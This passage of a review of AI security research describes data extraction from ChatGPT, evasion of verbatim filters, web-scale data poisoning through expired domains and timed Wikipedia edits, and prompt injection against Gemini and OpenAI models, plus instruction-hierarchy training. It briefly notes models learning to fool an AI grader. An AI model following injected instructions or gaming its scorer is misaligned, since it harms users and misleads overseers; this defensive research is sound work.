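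The team then found that asking the model to repeat text endlessly could push it out of its assistant style. The model eventually stopped repeating and produced ordinary web text, much of it nonsense but some of it copied from training data. It copied training data about 150 times as often as under the earlier prompts. With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct examples, including contact details for dozens of people, an exact bitcoin address and the whole abstract of a paper in *Nature*. The longest example, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters.

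The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other production model they tried, so it is weak evidence of how easily anyone could extract data from current systems. The broader and more lasting finding was that alignment training had changed how the model usually responded but left the memorized text in its weights. Tests that used only ordinary conversation had not revealed this. Blocking one kind of request would also leave the memorized text in place.

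### Why blocking exact copies fails

A company could instead leave the model unchanged and block any output that matches the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that does this perfectly. Choquette-Choo is the seventh of the paper's eight authors.

Memorized information still got through the filter. People could get around it by asking for the text in a slightly different style, and sometimes the original prompt was enough. A filter for exact matches is easy to evade because small changes to a passage can leave its meaning intact. For example, a filter that blocks a phone number written with hyphens will let through the same number written with spaces, which exposes its owner just as much.

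Nasr and colleagues counted only exact copies, to make their search practical, so their figures leave out near-copies.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

Exact matching can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may reproduce a long passage word for word even when that passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking passages that a model had reproduced, removing them from the training data, and training again.

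They trained GPT-2-style models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The team then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them.

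Near-copies explain most of this. The team searched the data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found close variants of every one. Many came from templated web pages. A genealogy site, for instance, used the same questions about origins and coats of arms for every surname. If the page for one family is missing, the model can learn the wording from the others and take the name from the prompt.

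The team also tried a stricter deletion rule, removing any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The model could then reproduce only about 1% of the passages, but the rule removed 31% of the training data. The passages it could still reproduce were mostly patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case of a model creatively inventing a passage that happened to match a deleted one.

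*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the set-up with OLMo-2-1B, another open model. Many of the passages this model completed were also software licences and other boilerplate, the kinds of text most likely to have near-copies.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues produced such completions deliberately. They took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and briefly trained the models on those versions. Replacing tokens at random worked very well. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original exactly after training on versions with half the tokens replaced. Randomly switching between capital and small letters also worked well, but cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed. Larger models generally did better.

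A dishonest developer could use this to train a model on a benchmark's answers and then truthfully report that the training data shared no long run of words with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also report other measures of overlap.

An exact completion is good evidence that a model learned from something very similar, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on a particular document. The distinction matters in a copyright dispute over whether a company used a certain source, but it matters less to someone whose phone number the model reveals, since a near-copy that contains the number is just as harmful.

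Nasr and colleagues' results for open models are unaffected, because they checked the actual training data. For ChatGPT, they could only show that the same text existed on the web. That evidence is convincing for a random string such as a bitcoin address, which the model could hardly have worked out from other text. It is weaker for terms of service or copyright notices, which exist in many slightly different versions. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 comparison with unseen text addresses part of this problem.

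The deletion experiment also bears on machine unlearning. SISA was designed to meet the standard of retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. Liu and colleagues retrained their models this way, and the new models still produced some of the deleted passages.

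## Poisoned data, prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Developers collect much of their training data from the open web, where strangers control what each page contains. Data poisoning means tampering with that data to change how the resulting model behaves. By 2023, researchers had published hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, but they usually assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice. Choquette-Choo is third of the paper's nine authors.

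### Datasets that change after publication

The LAION-400M dataset is a list of web addresses for about 400 million pictures, with a caption for each. Storing the pictures would be expensive, and publishing copies would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on them has to download them from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can replace the pictures at the old addresses while the captions in the dataset stay the same.

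At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, and the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Compiling COYO-700M's list of pictures had taken nearly a year, so on the day it came out, domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of them.

Such small shares can be enough to make a model mislabel pictures. The team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the team had picked. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time.

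The team bought a few expired domains for each dataset to find out whether people still downloaded these lists, and counted the requests without serving any pictures. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none.

Wikipedia has a related weakness. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the team could predict roughly when each article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before the copy stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this. The estimates don't account for Wikipedia's limits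 on rapid editing, so a real attacker would probably achieve much less.

For lists of addresses, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. A downloader can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea: four from LAION, including LAION-400M, and two Conceptual Captions datasets. The team also added an optional check to the tool that most people use for these downloads.

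The check also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons, since websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors review recent changes. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no editors and no trusted original for comparison.

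### Why failed text attacks proved little

An attacker can also manipulate a model's input after training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested chatbots trained to avoid harmful output. Choquette-Choo is the third of eleven authors.

The best automatic text attack they tried searched for a string of up to 30 tokens that would make a model produce a chosen abusive phrase. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot with safety training.

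This could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attack was weak. To find out, the team built a set of problems with known solutions. They tried vast numbers of short inputs on GPT-2 to find some that produced a very unlikely word, then tested whether automatic attacks could find inputs that produced the same word. The best attack solved only 11.1% of the problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since it failed on most problems known to be solvable, its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

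Attacking with pictures was easier than with text, because an attacker with access to the model's weights can calculate which tiny changes to the pixels' colours will help. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust a prompt this finely. The team tried the picture attack on several open models that accept images, and produced the chosen abusive output every time. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, contained an unmodified copy of Vicuna.

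The models could therefore still produce the harmful behaviour after safety training. The team conjectured that stronger text attacks would also elicit it, but they could not prove this, because a picture might put a model into a state that no text can produce. Their measure of harm was also crude, because it was based only on the presence of particular words. A model that swore and then said it was joking counted as a successful attack.

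### Instructions hidden in emails and calendars

Anyone, not just the user, can send text to an assistant that reads email. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text, and the assistant may follow them because models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from the material they are working on.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its models against these attacks. Choquette-Choo is ninth of the fourteen authors. The paper credits him with implementing one of the defences and giving high-level guidance.

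The team wrote thousands of artificial conversations in which a user reveals something private, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry. The email or entry contains the attacker's text. An attack counts as successful only if Gemini calls a function that would pass the private information to the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work across many conversations.

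Software writes these attack texts by trying one on Gemini, measuring the result, revising it and trying again. Google runs the tests continuously on past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one attack method succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

The team then tested eight defences, first with texts written against the undefended model, as many academic studies do, and then with new texts that the software wrote with each defence switched on. Across three attack methods, the new texts worked at least as well as the original ones in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the defence had probably made it harder for the software to identify which revisions helped, while leaving the model vulnerable to texts written against the undefended model. Shi and colleagues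 therefore recommend testing with both kinds of text.

Choquette-Choo's defence was a perplexity filter, a known technique that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Even at a setting that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter can catch strings of random tokens, but two of the three attack methods produce ordinary sentences.

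Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with responses that ignored them and did what the user had asked. On 1,799 prompts written against Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Results were less encouraging for new attacks written against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often these obtained a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
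|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (develops the most promising attempts further) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (one model writes, another suggests changes) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random tokens and keeps those that help) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose the most effective method, and TAP still worked nearly every time in the calendar scenario. Google had left the calendar function out of the training data to see whether the protection would carry over. The Beam Search results for Gemini 2.0 support the 2023 conjecture that searching over tokens could work on a modern chatbot, although these attacks aimed to leak data rather than produce abuse.

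A simple warning helped more against TAP. When the team followed the calendar entry with a reminder not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits their simple tests, in which the attacker wants only one extra function call. It would also hinder users who want the assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

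The training did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability. More capable models were not necessarily more secure, and those that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. All these tests were on the models alone, without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI proposed in 2024, deals with the confusion between instructions and data more directly. It ranks the text a model receives by its source. System messages from the model's provider come first, followed by messages from an application's developer, messages from the user, and the results of tools such as web searches.

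Guo and colleagues define the rule by starting with all possible responses and going down the ranks. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next source's instructions, then

new B = B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants answers in a certain format and the user asks for French. The model can satisfy all three. If a web page then contains an instruction to reveal the PIN, following it would violate the system message, so the model should ignore it.

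IH-Challenge, their dataset of March 2026, trains models to follow this rule. Choquette-Choo is fourth of its thirteen authors. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training favours those that score highly. If another language model gives the scores, the model in training may learn to fool it, so Guo and colleagues chose tasks that a short program can score, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. The program checks only whether the response obeys the higher-ranked instruction, so it works whatever the attacker writes. The tasks are also easy, so a low score reflects a failure to respect the ranking rather than a lack of skill.

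A model could score well on many such tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message says is not secret. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. When the team left these tasks out, resistance to attack rose slightly, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

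Each task leaves a gap for a lower-ranked message. During training, an attacker model with no safety training fills this gap. It reads the higher-ranked instruction, writes a message that conflicts with it, tests the message on the model being trained and uses the scores to revise it. After a limited number of attempts, the final message goes into the task. The attacker is not trained during this process, but its messages become harder to resist because the model it tests them on keeps improving.

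The team trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in this way.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

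The results from human attackers are some of the best evidence, because the attackers could revise their attacks and earned bounties for succeeding. They made more attempts per task against the trained model but succeeded less often. The perfect score on prompt injection is weaker evidence because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. Gemini 2.5 had also looked much safer than it was when tested on a fixed set.

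Guo and colleagues report several limits. Users liked the trained model's style slightly less, which is consistent with its lower chat score. When the team trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, though adding a monitor that checked each answer slowed the attacker down. Because programs mark the answers, the dataset is limited to simple tasks and excludes attempts to obtain harmful advice, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. The approach depends on models applying what they learn from PINs and banned words to very different situations, and the benchmark results suggest that they do so to a considerable extent.

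### Training the attacker as well

The IH-Challenge paper ended with the question of what would happen if the attacker and defender trained together. Four months later, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GPT-Red*. Choquette-Choo is second of the eighteen authors and one of six co-leads.

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. Training rewards it for causing genuine failures and rewards the defending models for resisting its attacks and completing their original task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, it tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so the team trained it against many models. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

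Guo and colleagues had suspected that joint training would need rewards that a program can check. Wallace and colleagues kept such rewards for conflicts between chat messages, but also trained on attempts to obtain harmful advice, which they scored against written criteria. They restricted the attacker to changes a real outsider could make, such as editing one search result, and gave it no reward for breaking the rules.

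In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than the human competitors had. Humans may think of kinds of attack that it never tries, so this doesn't make it better than people in general.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which the paper calls its most robust model to date. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.6 had not trained on those scenarios, but it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. In tests with other attacks and tasks that the team had kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is still far from solved.

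### A missing kind of conflict

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, analysed IH-Challenge and found that it lacks conflicts between two goals, as does HieraSuite, a similar dataset from NVIDIA. They divide a task into goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in exactly three bullet points" is a constraint. Choquette-Choo was not involved in the work.

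They made 9,544 such conflicts from simple text-processing instructions. For example, the system message might tell the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user's message tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The model should tag the user's instruction without carrying it out. As in IH-Challenge, a program can work out the right answer, but the model learns a broader lesson, which is to treat a lower-ranked message as material to work on even when it reads like an order.

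They measured the share of its normal performance that a model keeps when a conflict is present. Training two small open models on these examples raised that share on benchmarks unlike the training tasks, by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points.

Adding the examples to part of HieraSuite improved results by 18.0 and 10.5 points over that part alone. The combined set was about two and a half times as large, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data. Chen and colleagues did not add their examples to IH-Challenge. They tested only on fixed benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold against an attacker who adapts.
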